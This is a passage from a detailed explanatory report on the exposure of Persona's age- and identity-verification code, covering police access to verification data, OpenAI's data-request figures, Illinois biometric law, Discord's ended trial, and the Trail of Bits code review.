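OpenAI has the account details, the conversations and the result of an age check, while Persona has the pictures until it deletes them. An investigator who wants the pictures could serve an order on Persona or try to make OpenAI retrieve them. An order to OpenAI might cover files on Persona's systems, depending on the order's terms and on what OpenAI can access there.

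### Demands from American authorities

American police can get a user's data with a subpoena, a search warrant or another court order, even without a reporting form in Persona's software. A subpoena is a demand for records that a prosecutor or agency can often issue without asking a judge first. A search warrant is harder to get, because a judge must find probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Other court orders are generally harder to get than a subpoena but easier than a warrant.

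Under a policy in force since 1 January, OpenAI (2026) requires at least a subpoena or its equivalent before it gives American authorities information such as a user's name, email address or payment details, and a warrant or its equivalent before it gives them the content of conversations. The request must identify the account, the period and the kinds of records wanted, and OpenAI supplies only what the request specifies.

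It isn't obvious where identity checks fit into this scheme. A verified date of birth resembles the basic account information that OpenAI would release under a subpoena. A passport photo sent to Persona doesn't clearly count as either account information or content, which OpenAI defines as material that people put into or get out of its services, such as text or files.

Persona has its own rule for face scans. Its notice for Illinois residents lists when it would disclose a scan, including under a legal requirement or "a warrant or subpoena issued by a court". This partly answers a question that Song left open in February, when vmfunc asked whether police could get the data of people who had failed a check, and by what legal process. The notice doesn't distinguish between people who pass and people who fail. Song later wrote that Trail of Bits had found no evidence of a back door for law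 enforcement, but investigators can use a subpoena to get the data without one.

Suppose a man in Ohio verifies his age for ChatGPT on 1 June. If Persona keeps to OpenAI's deadline, it will have deleted his selfie by 8 June. A detective who arrives with a warrant on 20 June could then get his date of birth from OpenAI, but not the selfie. If he had verified as a developer instead, his passport photo might be available until the following June.

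The detective could also ask OpenAI to preserve the data while she seeks a warrant. Under federal law, OpenAI must preserve existing records for 90 days on request, and for another 90 if the authority asks again. She would have to make the request within the week, and it might not stop Persona from deleting the data.

In an emergency, OpenAI may disclose data without a court document if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. The officer requesting the data must explain why there is no time for legal process and how the data would help. Persona reserves a similar power in its policy for people whose data it controls, such as LinkedIn users. Its policy for people who verify through other clients has no equivalent clause.

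OpenAI normally notifies users before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids this or a warning could be dangerous. If a ban on notice expires, it tells the user then. A person named in a suspicious activity report cannot expect to be told, even later.

### Requests from Canada and other countries

OpenAI's American company serves most users, including those in Canada, so the Royal Canadian Mounted Police would normally send a request to the United States. OpenAI may accept a Canadian order directly if a company in Canada would have to obey it and the disclosure is consistent with American law, international human rights norms and OpenAI's own policies.

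If OpenAI doesn't accept the order, the Canadian authorities can use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to obtain evidence through the second country's courts. The policy also allows letters rogatory, which are formal requests from one country's courts to another's, and agreements that let foreign authorities approach American companies directly. A treaty request involves more officials and generally takes longer, which matters because a selfie may be kept for only a week.

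OpenAI Ireland serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. To demand those users' data, Irish authorities need an order authorised by a judge, and authorities elsewhere generally have to go through the Irish legal system. Persona stores data mainly in the United States and Germany, and may keep a European user's ID in either country.

### How often governments ask OpenAI for data

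OpenAI publishes figures every six months. They show that governments do obtain ChatGPT users' data, and that requests have risen quickly.

| Requests received | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Account information, without content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 |

The earliest column comes from OpenAI's report for late 2024, and the latest from its *Trust & transparency* page, which doesn't show how many requests led to a disclosure. OpenAI's report for late 2025 does include those figures. In those six months, the company disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 requests for account information, 62 of the 75 requests for content, and only one of the ten emergency requests. Together, these disclosures covered roughly 390 accounts.

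OpenAI reports national security requests separately, and American law lets companies disclose these only in wide ranges. For late 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 requests, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts, so the actual number of requests could be anywhere from zero to nearly as many as the ordinary requests.

The figures don't show whether any of the disclosed data came from an identity or age check. They also leave out requests that authorities sent to Persona. But they are much better evidence of data reaching governments than the filing forms in Persona's code, because OpenAI reports that the disclosures happened.

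### Reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative

OpenAI also contacts the authorities without being asked. The largest share of its reports concerns child sexual abuse material, which American law requires online services to report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. OpenAI sent the Center 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests for user data in the same period.

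Reports to the police about possible violence are much rarer, but OpenAI has lowered its threshold for them. In June 2025, its software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to OpenAI's letter to Canada's AI minister, human reviewers examined the account and the company banned it. They did not refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

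After the shooting, Canadian politicians summoned OpenAI's leaders. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, then wrote that the company would refer the same account to police if it discovered it today, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* adds that OpenAI promised to report threats even if the user had not named a target or a time.

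OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which summarises a company post of 30 October. OpenAI did not break the figure down by country or type of threat, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that there was no earlier figure for comparison. Regular reports are due to start in early 2027. Until then, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the people referred were dangerous, or how many would not have been referred under the old threshold.

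These referrals start with what a user types into ChatGPT, and OpenAI can make them without Persona. An age check could still make a referral more useful to the police, since it may give OpenAI a verified date of birth to pass on. OpenAI has not said whether its referrals include such details.

### The Illinois biometric law

Illinois has one of the strictest American laws on face scans, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. Before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the scan. The person must then consent in writing, and an electronic signature is enough. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the scans, and destroy each one when it has served its original purpose or three years after the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

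Persona's three-year limit probably comes from BIPA. Another identity company, Authenticating.com, cites the law in its *Biometric Information Retention and Destruction Policy* and uses the same period. BIPA would also explain why Persona has a deadline for face scans but not for passport photos, because the law's definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs.

Persona's wording omits the law's phrase "whichever comes first". It promises to destroy scans on completion "or within three years", according to the client's instructions. If the only purpose of a scan is to match a selfie to a passport, that purpose is complete within minutes, and keeping the scan for another year would be hard to defend. Persona would presumably answer that it also collects scans to detect and investigate fraud, which takes longer. Its policy lists this purpose, but a court might examine how clearly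 the consent screen stated it.

People can sue under BIPA without waiting for the state to act. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* gives the damages as $1,000 to $5,000 "per violation". The lower figure is for negligence and the higher for intentional or reckless violations. "Per violation" is now slightly misleading, because Illinois amended the law in 2024 so that a person a company scans repeatedly in the same way can recover only once.

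If a company had scanned 20,000 people in Illinois without proper consent, the damages for negligence alone could still reach $20 million. With this kind of liability in mind, vmfunc asked whether Persona had assessed its compliance with BIPA, but Song did not answer. Persona's policy includes a notice for Illinois residents and a statement that it collects biometric data only with express consent, so the company has evidently considered the law. This doesn't show that every client's consent screen meets the standard.

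BIPA exempts financial institutions that are subject to the federal financial privacy law, so the bank customer in Chicago couldn't use it against her own bank. That exemption wouldn't prevent a neighbour who scanned his face for ChatGPT from using BIPA against OpenAI. His claim might be harder to make if he had only taken a selfie to prove his age. Persona describes the scan it uses for age estimates as "non-uniquely identifying", and could argue that the law doesn't cover a scan that can't identify anybody.

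Persona's policy also contains a waiver under which US residents agree to bring any dispute individually and not as part of a class action. The waiver expressly covers claims about face scans, and extends to disputes with Persona's clients if Persona could be liable. Few people would hire a lawyer over $1,000, so the waiver could remove most of BIPA's practical threat if a court enforced it. The court would first have to decide whether someone who was sent to Persona to take a selfie in order to use a chatbot had really agreed to the waiver.

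## What Discord, other companies and regulators did

About 17 hours before the researchers published their analysis, Discord said that its trial of Persona was over. Many people still came to believe that the exposed code had ended the trial. vmfunc lists the end of the trial among the events after the first post. Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your “Age Verification” Check* (2026) presents it as Discord's response to the exposure.

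### The trial in the UK

On 9 February, Discord (2026) announced that from early March, all of its more than 200 million monthly users would get settings suitable for teenagers. It would blur sensitive images and close age-restricted channels to anyone it had not confirmed as an adult. It would use a model to recognise most adults from their account activity. The rest could record a video selfie or submit an ID, and Discord promised that the selfies would never leave users' devices.

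Users reacted badly, partly because hackers had obtained the ID images of about 70,000 of them the year before. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the hackers got in through 5CA, a customer service contractor. The day after the announcement, Discord clarified that it would not ask everyone for a face scan or an ID.

Discord's usual partner for age checks was k-ID, but on 12 February PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some people in the UK were seeing prompts from Persona instead. A user had found an experiment labelled "2025-10-age-verification-persona" in Discord's software, which suggests that Discord had been preparing it since October. By the next day, PiunikaWeb had found a notice on Discord's help pages telling UK users that they might be part of an experiment in which Persona would store their information for up to seven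 days.

That was hard to reconcile with the promise about selfies. Song told Gioino that Persona had in fact deleted the data immediately after each check, but the data must still have reached Persona first.

Discord deleted the notice on 15 February, according to MediaPost's *Discord Ditches Age-Verification Partner Following User Backlash*. This didn't calm users. heise online's *After user protests* describes them accusing the company of lying about face scans and IDs. Also on 15 February, the campaigners at the Open Rights Group objected that people in the UK might have to give face scans to a company backed by Peter Thiel. All of this happened before anyone published Persona's code.

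### Why the trial ended

Discord told Kotaku that its work with Persona had been a "limited test", which was now over. The exposed code was almost certainly not the reason it ended, because Discord's answer was public before the researchers published. PiunikaWeb reported the answer in an update timed at 11:08 am on 16 February in India, which was 9:38 pm on 15 February in San Francisco. The researchers' post appeared at 2:30 the following afternoon, San Francisco time. Discord could in theory have found the exposed files earlier, but Persona itself learned of them only from the post.

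Public criticism of Persona is a more plausible reason for the test ending, but Discord denies that too. Two news sites changed their stories after hearing from the company. PC Gamer's *Discord delays its global age verification after upsetting almost everyone on Earth* now carries a correction giving Discord's position that the test ended as scheduled, before the 9 February announcement. HotHardware's *Discord Concludes Persona Age Check Pilot As UK Privacy Concerns Erupt* originally had a headline saying Discord had dropped Persona after users complained.

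The dates given for Discord's test do not quite match. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, writes in *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* that the test took place in January. If so, Discord's help page still carried a notice about it for UK users two weeks into February. Gioino also puts the trial in February. A forgotten notice and some leftover prompts would explain most of the discrepancy, and both companies told her that the partnership had lasted less than a month. But Discord is the only source for the scheduled end date.

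A scheduled end also doesn't explain why Discord didn't keep Persona afterwards. Vishnevskiy says it was because any company estimating ages from faces for Discord must now do so entirely on the user's device, and Persona "did not meet that bar". He calls this requirement new, so Discord may have adopted it in response to the criticism, but it matches what Discord had promised all its users on 9 February.

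On 24 February, Discord responded to the criticism by postponing the worldwide launch to the second half of 2026. Vishnevskiy promised to name every verification company Discord uses, add alternatives such as credit cards, and publicly explain how the age model works. PC Gamer noted that Discord made these commitments only after the outcry.

Discord launched the revised system on 22 September and expects to ask fewer than 10% of users to confirm their age. Some of the new methods need neither an ID nor a selfie. McConvey (2026) reports in *Discord launches age-adaptive design, says 90% of users won’t need active checks* that k-ID handles the remaining checks.

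### Persona's other customers

OpenAI did not immediately respond when DL News asked it about the researchers' findings, and it was still using Persona for age checks in late November. Gioino reported on 24 February that Roblox and Lime were also still using Persona, and that Persona handled LinkedIn's identity checks. Her article has comments from Discord and Persona but none from these other customers. Roblox was using Persona to estimate ages and check IDs before letting people chat, according to Biometric Update's *Persona pushes back against fears its age assurance tech isn’t secure*.

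In April, about two months after the exposure, Anthropic, another AI company, began using Persona to check a government ID and a selfie from some users of its chatbot Claude. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported that Anthropic expected to do this in a "small number of cases". When Anthropic explained why it had chosen Persona, it cited the company's technology, privacy controls and security safeguards but didn't mention the February dispute. By August, Anthropic was also verifying businesses.

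Discord's objection to Persona would not have helped Anthropic choose a supplier, because Anthropic wanted to know who a person was, which required somebody to examine a document. Discord only needed to know whether someone was an adult, which software on a phone can estimate.

Anthropic then changed its privacy policy, effective 8 July, to cover scans of passports and driving licences, selfies and face templates. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) cites a spokesperson, Michael Aciman, who said that the change concerned a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that the identity check gave them a way to appeal.

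Biometric Update reported that some Claude users complained about the choice of Persona because of its link to Thiel's Founders Fund. The fund has invested in Anthropic itself and, according to Kotaku, in OpenAI, which makes the rival chatbot ChatGPT.

By the end of October, several holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, had told Tech Times UK (*Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans*, 2026) or said publicly that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that the nationality shown on their passports was the reason.

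### Threats against Persona's staff

Some readers of the first post believed that the Persona employees it named were helping the US government track immigrants, which led to the violent threats. On 17 February, Song asked vmfunc to replace the employees' names with those of Persona's founders and executives, arguing that any public anger should be aimed at him.

vmfunc took the names down the next day but did not put the executives' names up. Song said that the executives had agreed, but vmfunc had only his word for it, and pointed out that people may not feel free to refuse their employer. vmfunc also posted a message asking people to stop the harassment. By then, copies of the list existed in about a dozen archives.

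vmfunc said the list was meant for the friends, relatives and colleagues of the people on it, and was never a list of targets. This is a weak justification, because those readers already knew where these people worked, so only strangers learned something from the list. vmfunc later accepted that the people who write comments in code do not decide what a company builds.

Song wrote late on 18 February that the removal had greatly reduced the fear among those named. But harassment of the company as a whole was still growing because the post was reaching more people. vmfunc, who was 20, was also receiving abuse.

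Gioino describes one of the milder attacks on Song, in which a user mocked him for having a verification badge but no photograph on his LinkedIn profile. Song replied that the purpose of verification is that people shouldn't have to show their faces to everyone to prove they are real.

### Laws and official action

Gioino and Biometric Update covered the affair soon after the exposure, and neither reported an official inquiry into Persona. A regulator would hardly have had time to open one by then, so these reports are little evidence of what regulators did later. Canadian politicians summoned OpenAI's leaders in 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, not identity checks.

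Meanwhile, lawmakers were creating more work for companies like Persona. The UK and Australia already required age checks for some content when Discord announced its plan. Brazil's law took effect on 17 March, and by September Discord had also introduced legally required checks in Texas.

ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that Tony Evers, the governor of Wisconsin, vetoed an age-verification bill in April because of the privacy risks of collecting IDs and biometric data. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned of gaps in the government's privacy guidance on AI and identity checks, and was worried about how much sensitive data a few suppliers hold. ID Tech Wire doesn't connect either event to the exposure of Persona's code.

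### The argument about compulsory age checks

In Techdirt, Masnick argues that laws requiring age checks make companies build large stores of IDs and face scans, which hackers will inevitably break into. He treats Persona as the latest example, but it is a poor one because the exposed server held code and no customer data. He also suggests that checking your age for voice chat could leave you with a permanent wildlife-trafficking risk score, but the wildlife project belongs to the Canadian reporting form, not to age checks.

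The theft of the 70,000 Discord IDs is much better evidence for Masnick's argument. He attributes it to an age-verification company, but the EFF (2026), an American digital-rights group, explains that Discord had routed ID uploads through its general customer-support system. This arguably strengthens his point, because the passport images people had submitted to prove their age ended up with a contractor that answered support requests.

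The EFF has further objections that would remain even if nobody ever stole the data:

- Some people, such as abuse survivors and political dissidents, need to speak anonymously, and may leave a service that asks for their ID even if it promises to delete it.
- Software that estimates age from a face is less reliable for people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with disabilities.
- Those whom the software gets wrong may then need an ID, which millions of people don't have.

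The EFF therefore asks companies not to introduce checks where no law requires them, as Discord planned to do in most of the world.

The researchers doubted that the checks work at all. vmfunc told L33tz that ordinary people would be unable to get round them, while people with bad intentions always would. This may underestimate ordinary people, since PiunikaWeb says that users have fooled Reddit's Persona check with virtual cameras and the photo modes of video games. Plenty of teenagers, the people the checks are supposed to stop, know how to use those photo modes.

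Persona's case for age checks starts from a weakness of the older method, asking people their age, which is that anyone can easily lie. Song makes this point in *Performance learnings from deployed age assurance technologies*, a set of slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website. He compares the alternatives by how many people can use them, how much confidence they give in a person's age, and how easy they are to use. A government ID might give high confidence but score badly on how many people can use it. None of the three measures covers privacy, which most of Persona's critics were worried about.

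To protect privacy, Song separately recommended what the industry calls a double-blind check, in which the company checking the age doesn't learn which service the person wants to use, and the service doesn't learn who the person is. Biometric Update quoted him as saying that Persona ideally "should NOT know what you're doing". This would make it harder to connect somebody's passport with their conversations, but a thief could still take the passport image while Persona keeps it.

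Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, defended the company more than the idea of age checks, saying that it invests heavily in infrastructure, compliance and staff training, and that Thiel has no seat on its board and no role in its decisions. She also called some of the Discord users' concerns conspiracies. That was a fair description of the rumours about ICE, but many users had asked why Persona could keep their data for a week when Discord had promised that their selfies would stay on their phones.

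Biometric Update, which covers the industry, expected Persona to recover and was more concerned about its competitors. Most people can't tell one age-checking company from another, so a mistake by one damages trust in them all.

Discord's answer to critics was to collect less data. Estimating age on the user's phone leaves no selfie for anyone to steal, and a model that looks at account activity doesn't need a selfie. The EFF objects that activity-based models still collect and analyse data about people's behaviour. These models may also be unavailable where the laws are strictest. Vishnevskiy wrote in February that the UK, Australia and Brazil did not yet let Discord rely on its own model, so adults there who wanted age-restricted content would still have to verify their age through a company such as k-ID.

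## Persona's written answers and the Trail of Bits code review

Most of Song's denials come from ten emails that he and vmfunc exchanged in February. Song wrote six of them. He posted the early ones on X, and vmfunc later published all ten with commentary. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), vmfunc confirmed that Song's copies were genuine, so nobody disputes the wording, but the two sets differ on when the exchange began.

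vmfunc dates Song's first email to "4:10 AM PST" on 17 February and later praises him for writing at that hour. In Song's copy, the same email has the time 7:10 pm on 16 February. The difference is nine hours, the same as between California and central Europe, and Song's time is exactly when Harris says direct contact began. The email was therefore the first contact, and there is no overnight gap to explain. Another of Song's emails also differs by nine hours. In vmfunc's version, it arrives an hour and a half after vmfunc has replied to it. vmfunc probably mixed European and Pacific times and labelled them all as Pacific.

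Song therefore wrote less than five hours after the researchers published, and two hours after Persona's security team heard about the post.

### Why vmfunc refused a call

Song offered to answer "any/all of the 14 questions" in the post on a live call that same night, over Zoom, Google Meet, Signal or Discord. The post had 18. vmfunc declined because people misremember calls and later dispute quotations, and because the people whose passports Persona holds should be able to read the answers themselves. vmfunc was willing to talk on Signal if they recorded and published the conversation.

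vmfunc proposed that Song answer all 18 questions in writing, in as much detail as he liked, and promised to publish his replies unedited. If he couldn't answer something for legal, competitive or security reasons, he could say so, and vmfunc would record that without comment. Song agreed the same day to answer in writing and said that he would also do a recorded conversation afterwards if vmfunc still wanted one.

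When Song sent the screenshots about the name Onyx, he also asked vmfunc to remove employees' names from the post. vmfunc removed the names because of the threats, but would not rewrite the findings based on screenshots that outsiders could not authenticate. Thousands of people had already read the post, and vmfunc thought that changing it silently would be dishonest, so vmfunc offered to add a dated note instead. Song agreed and said he would not ask for more changes.

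vmfunc also told him what would carry more weight than screenshots: a signed statement on Persona's letterhead, a public post about the findings, and answers to the 18 questions. Persona produced the first within a day or so and the second, Harris's review, within a week.

### The signed declaration

Song had asked Persona's lawyers to draft the statement. He told vmfunc that it was "not the most legally standard", but that its wording covered past and future correspondence, including the screenshots and the answers he had yet to write.

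In the declaration, Song mainly vouches for other documents. This makes a lie more damaging to him, since vmfunc could point to a false answer and to his signature under it, but it doesn't make any answer easier to check. For answers he had not yet written, Song could only promise to tell the truth.

On 19 February, vmfunc posted the declaration while the emails it vouched for were still private. The post started the rumour that the Canadian projects tied Persona to the US government. Song complained that day that the post had led to "more misinformation, more outrage, and more threats". vmfunc said it would have been better to publish everything together or to wait.

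Song had asked vmfunc to publish their emails as soon as possible and warned that Persona might publish them too. vmfunc replied that publishing simultaneously would help readers compare the two versions. Song then posted the emails on X before vmfunc's analysis was ready. According to PiunikaWeb, vmfunc accused him of taking control of the story and called the move crisis communications rather than transparency. vmfunc also supplied an email that was missing from Song's first batch.

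Song apologised within minutes for an emotional response and said his exhausted team was working through the night. He still disputed that the researchers had practised responsible disclosure, which usually means giving a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. He cited guidelines from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and the Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics.

He had a point about the files. A day's private warning would have let Persona take them down before readers of the post learned where they were, and the researchers could still have published their findings. vmfunc's defence was that the information was already public and nobody was asking questions about it. That justifies writing about the code, but not publishing the post without warning Persona first.

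Song had deleted most of his posts by 20 February, and his exchange with vmfunc ended on friendly terms. He praised vmfunc's earlier research on passkeys, and vmfunc wrote that the emails had "restored some of my faith in how disclosure can work". vmfunc had published the whole correspondence by 24 February.

### The 18 questions

vmfunc counted six questions as answered, three as partly answered and nine as unanswered.

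| Subject | Answered | Partly answered | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and PEP lists | What OpenAI screened people against in 2023; whether it has a private list; why there are two versions of the PEP check | – | Why Ukraine is blocked |
| The government server | The name Onyx; how the source maps got there | – | Which agencies use it; why it has FINTRAC forms; whether FedRAMP's assessors saw the comment about encryption keys |
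| Face and document checks | – | – | What makes an "entity" suspicious; what the experimental models do; who authorised automatic rejection |
| Storage and access | How long Persona keeps face data | What happens to the data of people who are refused; what the AI assistant can read | – |
| Notice and legal compliance | – | Whether users know about the 269 checks | Whether they know about public-figure matching; whether Persona has assessed its compliance with BIPA |

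"Answered" here means Song replied directly, whether or not anyone has confirmed the reply. For example, the answer about Onyx is the Pokémon story.

Some of the other marks are debatable. vmfunc gave partial credit for the question about the 269 checks because Song had called some of the claims about Persona's abilities "patently false" on Twitter. That reply doesn't address whether users know about the checks. In it, Song also said Persona offers age checks that run on the user's device and had been open with Discord about the technology's limits. Discord later said it wasn't using Persona because Persona had no fully on-device check. Both accounts could be true if Discord found those limits unacceptable.

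The shared front end probably explains the FINTRAC forms, so vmfunc was a little harsh about them, although Song himself did not apply that explanation to the government server.

vmfunc's question about Ukraine seems to have been overlooked. The code blocked Ukraine along with countries under American sanctions, and vmfunc wanted to know why, since Ukraine as a whole is not under sanctions. vmfunc thought the choice might be OpenAI's. But the list of open questions that vmfunc sent Song on 20 February did not include this one. According to PiunikaWeb, Song's public promise to answer the remaining questions covered the same eleven as vmfunc's list.

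Song also did not name the agencies Persona was discussing contracts with. According to Biometric Update, Christie Kim, Persona's chief operating officer, told the news site Ars Technica that the company was "actively working on a couple of potential contracts". Song had used the same words in an email to vmfunc, so Kim's statement looks like the company's agreed line and adds little to his.

vmfunc saw a pattern in the answers. Song had dealt with OpenAI's screening, but had left the questions about the platform itself, which affect everybody who uses it. The table largely supports this, since he answered nothing about the face and document checks. Song's explanation was that he had first addressed the rumours causing the worst harassment. Persona may also be reluctant to describe its fraud checks in case fraudsters learn how to pass them. But vmfunc had offered to accept exactly that kind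 of reason, and Song did not give it.

On 18 February, Song hoped to finish the answers by the start of the following week, and asked vmfunc to publish early to calm the threats. On 24 February, Harris wrote that Persona was still working with the researchers on the remaining questions.

### What vmfunc could check

vmfunc ended the correspondence with two lists. The first has the facts that the researchers could check for themselves:

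- the age of the watchlist service's web address and its regular new certificates
- the service's dedicated server
- the contents of the exposed code, including the reporting forms and face checks
- the absence of any reference to ICE or Fivecast in that code

The second list has everything that relied on Song's word, including all his statements about how Persona's systems behave in use. Those statements cover which details OpenAI's service receives, whether it stores them, which features a client has switched on, and whether anyone has sent OpenAI users' data to FinCEN or FINTRAC.

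The division is useful, but some items on the second list are easier to check than others. Anyone can look for federal contracts, but confirming that the screening service keeps nothing would require internal records from Persona or OpenAI.

vmfunc told Song that the labels protected him as well, because a later confirmation would mean more if readers knew that a statement had been unverified at first. vmfunc had also written that Song's claim about biometric code in the OpenAI service would stand or fall if anyone ever audited that code. In June, Persona published the results of an audit.

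### How the code review worked

Persona commissioned the review from Trail of Bits and published its account on 22 June. Song says that most audits of the company don't involve reading code. In these audits, auditors look at policies, consent screens and deletion schedules, and interview staff. Trail of Bits compared the source code with "a specific set of claims" that Song had made.

The reviewers spent three engineering weeks on the work. An engineering week is one engineer's work for a week, so this could mean three people for one week or one person for three. They had four kinds of material:

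- the source code of the platform and its infrastructure, which includes the server code that vmfunc never saw
- the complete history of that code
- Persona's internal documents
- a live test system

The code's change history matters because the review came after the February dispute. Programmers normally keep code in a system that records every change, so if Persona had removed an embarrassing feature in March, the old version should still be there. The test system would have let the reviewers try features, but its settings may have differed from those of a real client's account. Persona gave the reviewers no access to customers' data.

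Three weeks is a fairly short time to review a platform of this size. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin security audit shows safe biometrics handling limited data collection* reports that an earlier Trail of Bits review took twice as much work. The client in that review, Tools for Humanity, makes the orb, a device that scans people's irises for the Worldcoin identity project. As with Persona, the reviewers tested claims that the client supplied. They found that the orb handled the iris data safely, but also reported four possible routes of attack and some "unconfirmed concerns".

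Song mentions no weaknesses of this kind in his post. He links to an attestation letter from Trail of Bits that sets out the exact claims and findings. But the post is his own summary, and he had an interest in the result. Trail of Bits publishes the reports its clients clear for release, so a client has considerable control over what outsiders can read.

### What the reviewers found

**Customer configuration.** According to Song, the reviewers confirmed that clients choose from the menu of checks, which they could establish from the code. Under the same heading, he says that most customers use few of the checks and that Persona requires a good reason and extra scrutiny before it allows the more sensitive ones. It is less clear how the reviewers could have confirmed these two points, because the number of checks in use depends on clients' settings and Persona's compliance staff do part of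 the scrutiny. Song may have added both points from his own knowledge.

The three-year retention limit is part of the code, so a client can't choose a longer period in its settings. But Song also writes that the reviewers found "no evidence that Persona retains biometric data, as defined by GDPR", the European Union's data-protection law. The limit seems unnecessary if Persona retains no biometric data.

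There are at least three ways to reconcile the two statements:

1. Song may mean that Persona keeps none of these data for its own purposes, and that the limit is for data it holds on clients' instructions.
2. He may have left out some words, and the reviewers found no evidence that Persona keeps the data for more than three years.
3. He may be relying on the legal definition. Under the GDPR, a photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when somebody processes it by technical means that can identify the person. Persona could delete the measurements of a face and keep the selfie.

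The third reading is the least likely, because Persona's policy allows it to keep face scans from identity checks for up to three years if the client wants this. The other two readings both fit the policy. The exact wording of the attestation letter should show which is right, but Song doesn't quote it. In either case, his summary is not a reason to assume that Persona deletes every face scan immediately.

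The limit is also set in code, and the reviewers could not look at customers' data to see whether Persona had deleted every file on time.

The reviewers found no private database behind Persona's watchlist endpoints. This supports Song's answer to the suspicion that OpenAI had a secret list of its own users. The review is the closest thing to the audit vmfunc had in mind, but Song does not say whether the reviewers tested his stronger claim about the biometric code in OpenAI's own service.

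Trail of Bits reviewed Persona's administrative tools, login systems and infrastructure and found no evidence of a back door for law enforcement, such as a special login that would let an officer search the records without asking Persona. The finding does not cover subpoenas or warrants, which Persona's staff could answer with their ordinary tools.

**Movement of face data.** The reviewers traced how biometric data enter and leave the systems they examined, and found no evidence that any route led to a financial or law-enforcement database. This does not rule out reports to FinCEN by Persona's banking clients, because a suspicious activity report can include a customer's name, address and passport number without any face data.

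**Onyx.** Trail of Bits found no connection between the application at the onyx address and Fivecast ONYX, the surveillance tool that ICE had bought. This is probably the most useful finding, because the reviewers could look for a connection in the server code and its history as well as in the front end. The claim that the name came from a Pokémon remains unverified, but it hardly matters if the two systems are unrelated.

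### How much "no evidence" is worth

Song acknowledges that no code review can prove that something doesn't exist, and that a company determined to hide something could do so without it showing up in the code. A clean result can still be good evidence, depending on how likely the reviewers were to find the thing if it was there.

Suppose someone thinks there is a probability *p* that a hidden connection exists, and that the reviewers would find it with probability *d*. If they find nothing, the probability falls to:

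```
p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)
```

A reader might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the connection exists. If it would be in the server code, where the reviewers might have had an 80% chance of finding it, a clean result should lower her estimate to about 2%. If it would be in a client's private settings, where their chance was perhaps 10%, her estimate should fall only to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same clean result can be strong evidence about Onyx and very weak evidence about what a particular client has done.

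Of the 18 questions, the review helps most with those about the private watchlist, the retention limit and Onyx, all three of which vmfunc had already marked as answered. It helps a little with the question of what happens to the data of people who are refused, since vmfunc had asked whether the police could access that data. Song's summary doesn't answer any of the nine unanswered questions.

Some of those questions might have been easy for the reviewers to answer. Anyone with the full source code could probably find out what SelfieSuspiciousEntityDetection looks for, or at least what data it uses. But Persona had asked Trail of Bits to test statements that Song had already made, and he had made none about this check. Other questions, such as whether Persona had assessed its compliance with the Illinois law, were outside the scope of any code review.

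### Whether the review tested the FinCEN denial

Song's denial that Persona sends OpenAI users' data to FinCEN or FINTRAC has three parts, and a code review can test some of them better than others.

The first part of the claim is that a client must supply its own filing credentials. The reviewers could have tested this by reading the code for the filing feature or trying to send a practice report from the test system without credentials. The second part is that Persona has no credentials of its own. The code might suggest this, but credentials can be stored outside it. The third part is that nobody has used the feature for OpenAI's data. Checking this would require access to OpenAI's settings and the record of past filings, and Persona did not let the reviewers see customer data.

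Song does not report a result for any of the three, and his summary never names FinCEN, FINTRAC or OpenAI. The review makes him somewhat more credible in general, because outsiders compared several of his other statements with the code and found nothing that contradicted them. The review did not directly test this statement, at least by his account.

Persona could arrange a better test without revealing users' identity documents. An auditor would only need to check whether OpenAI's account has filing credentials and whether the log contains any reports from that account. OpenAI would presumably have to agree to this.

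### The third part of the series

vmfunc had promised another part or a statement if Song answered the 12 questions that were still wholly or partly open. Persona expected one as well: Harris wrote that he would add a link to part three when it came out. His review, last updated on 25 February, links only to part two, and no third part appears to have followed. There also appears to be no published response to the Trail of Bits review from vmfunc or from an independent security expert.
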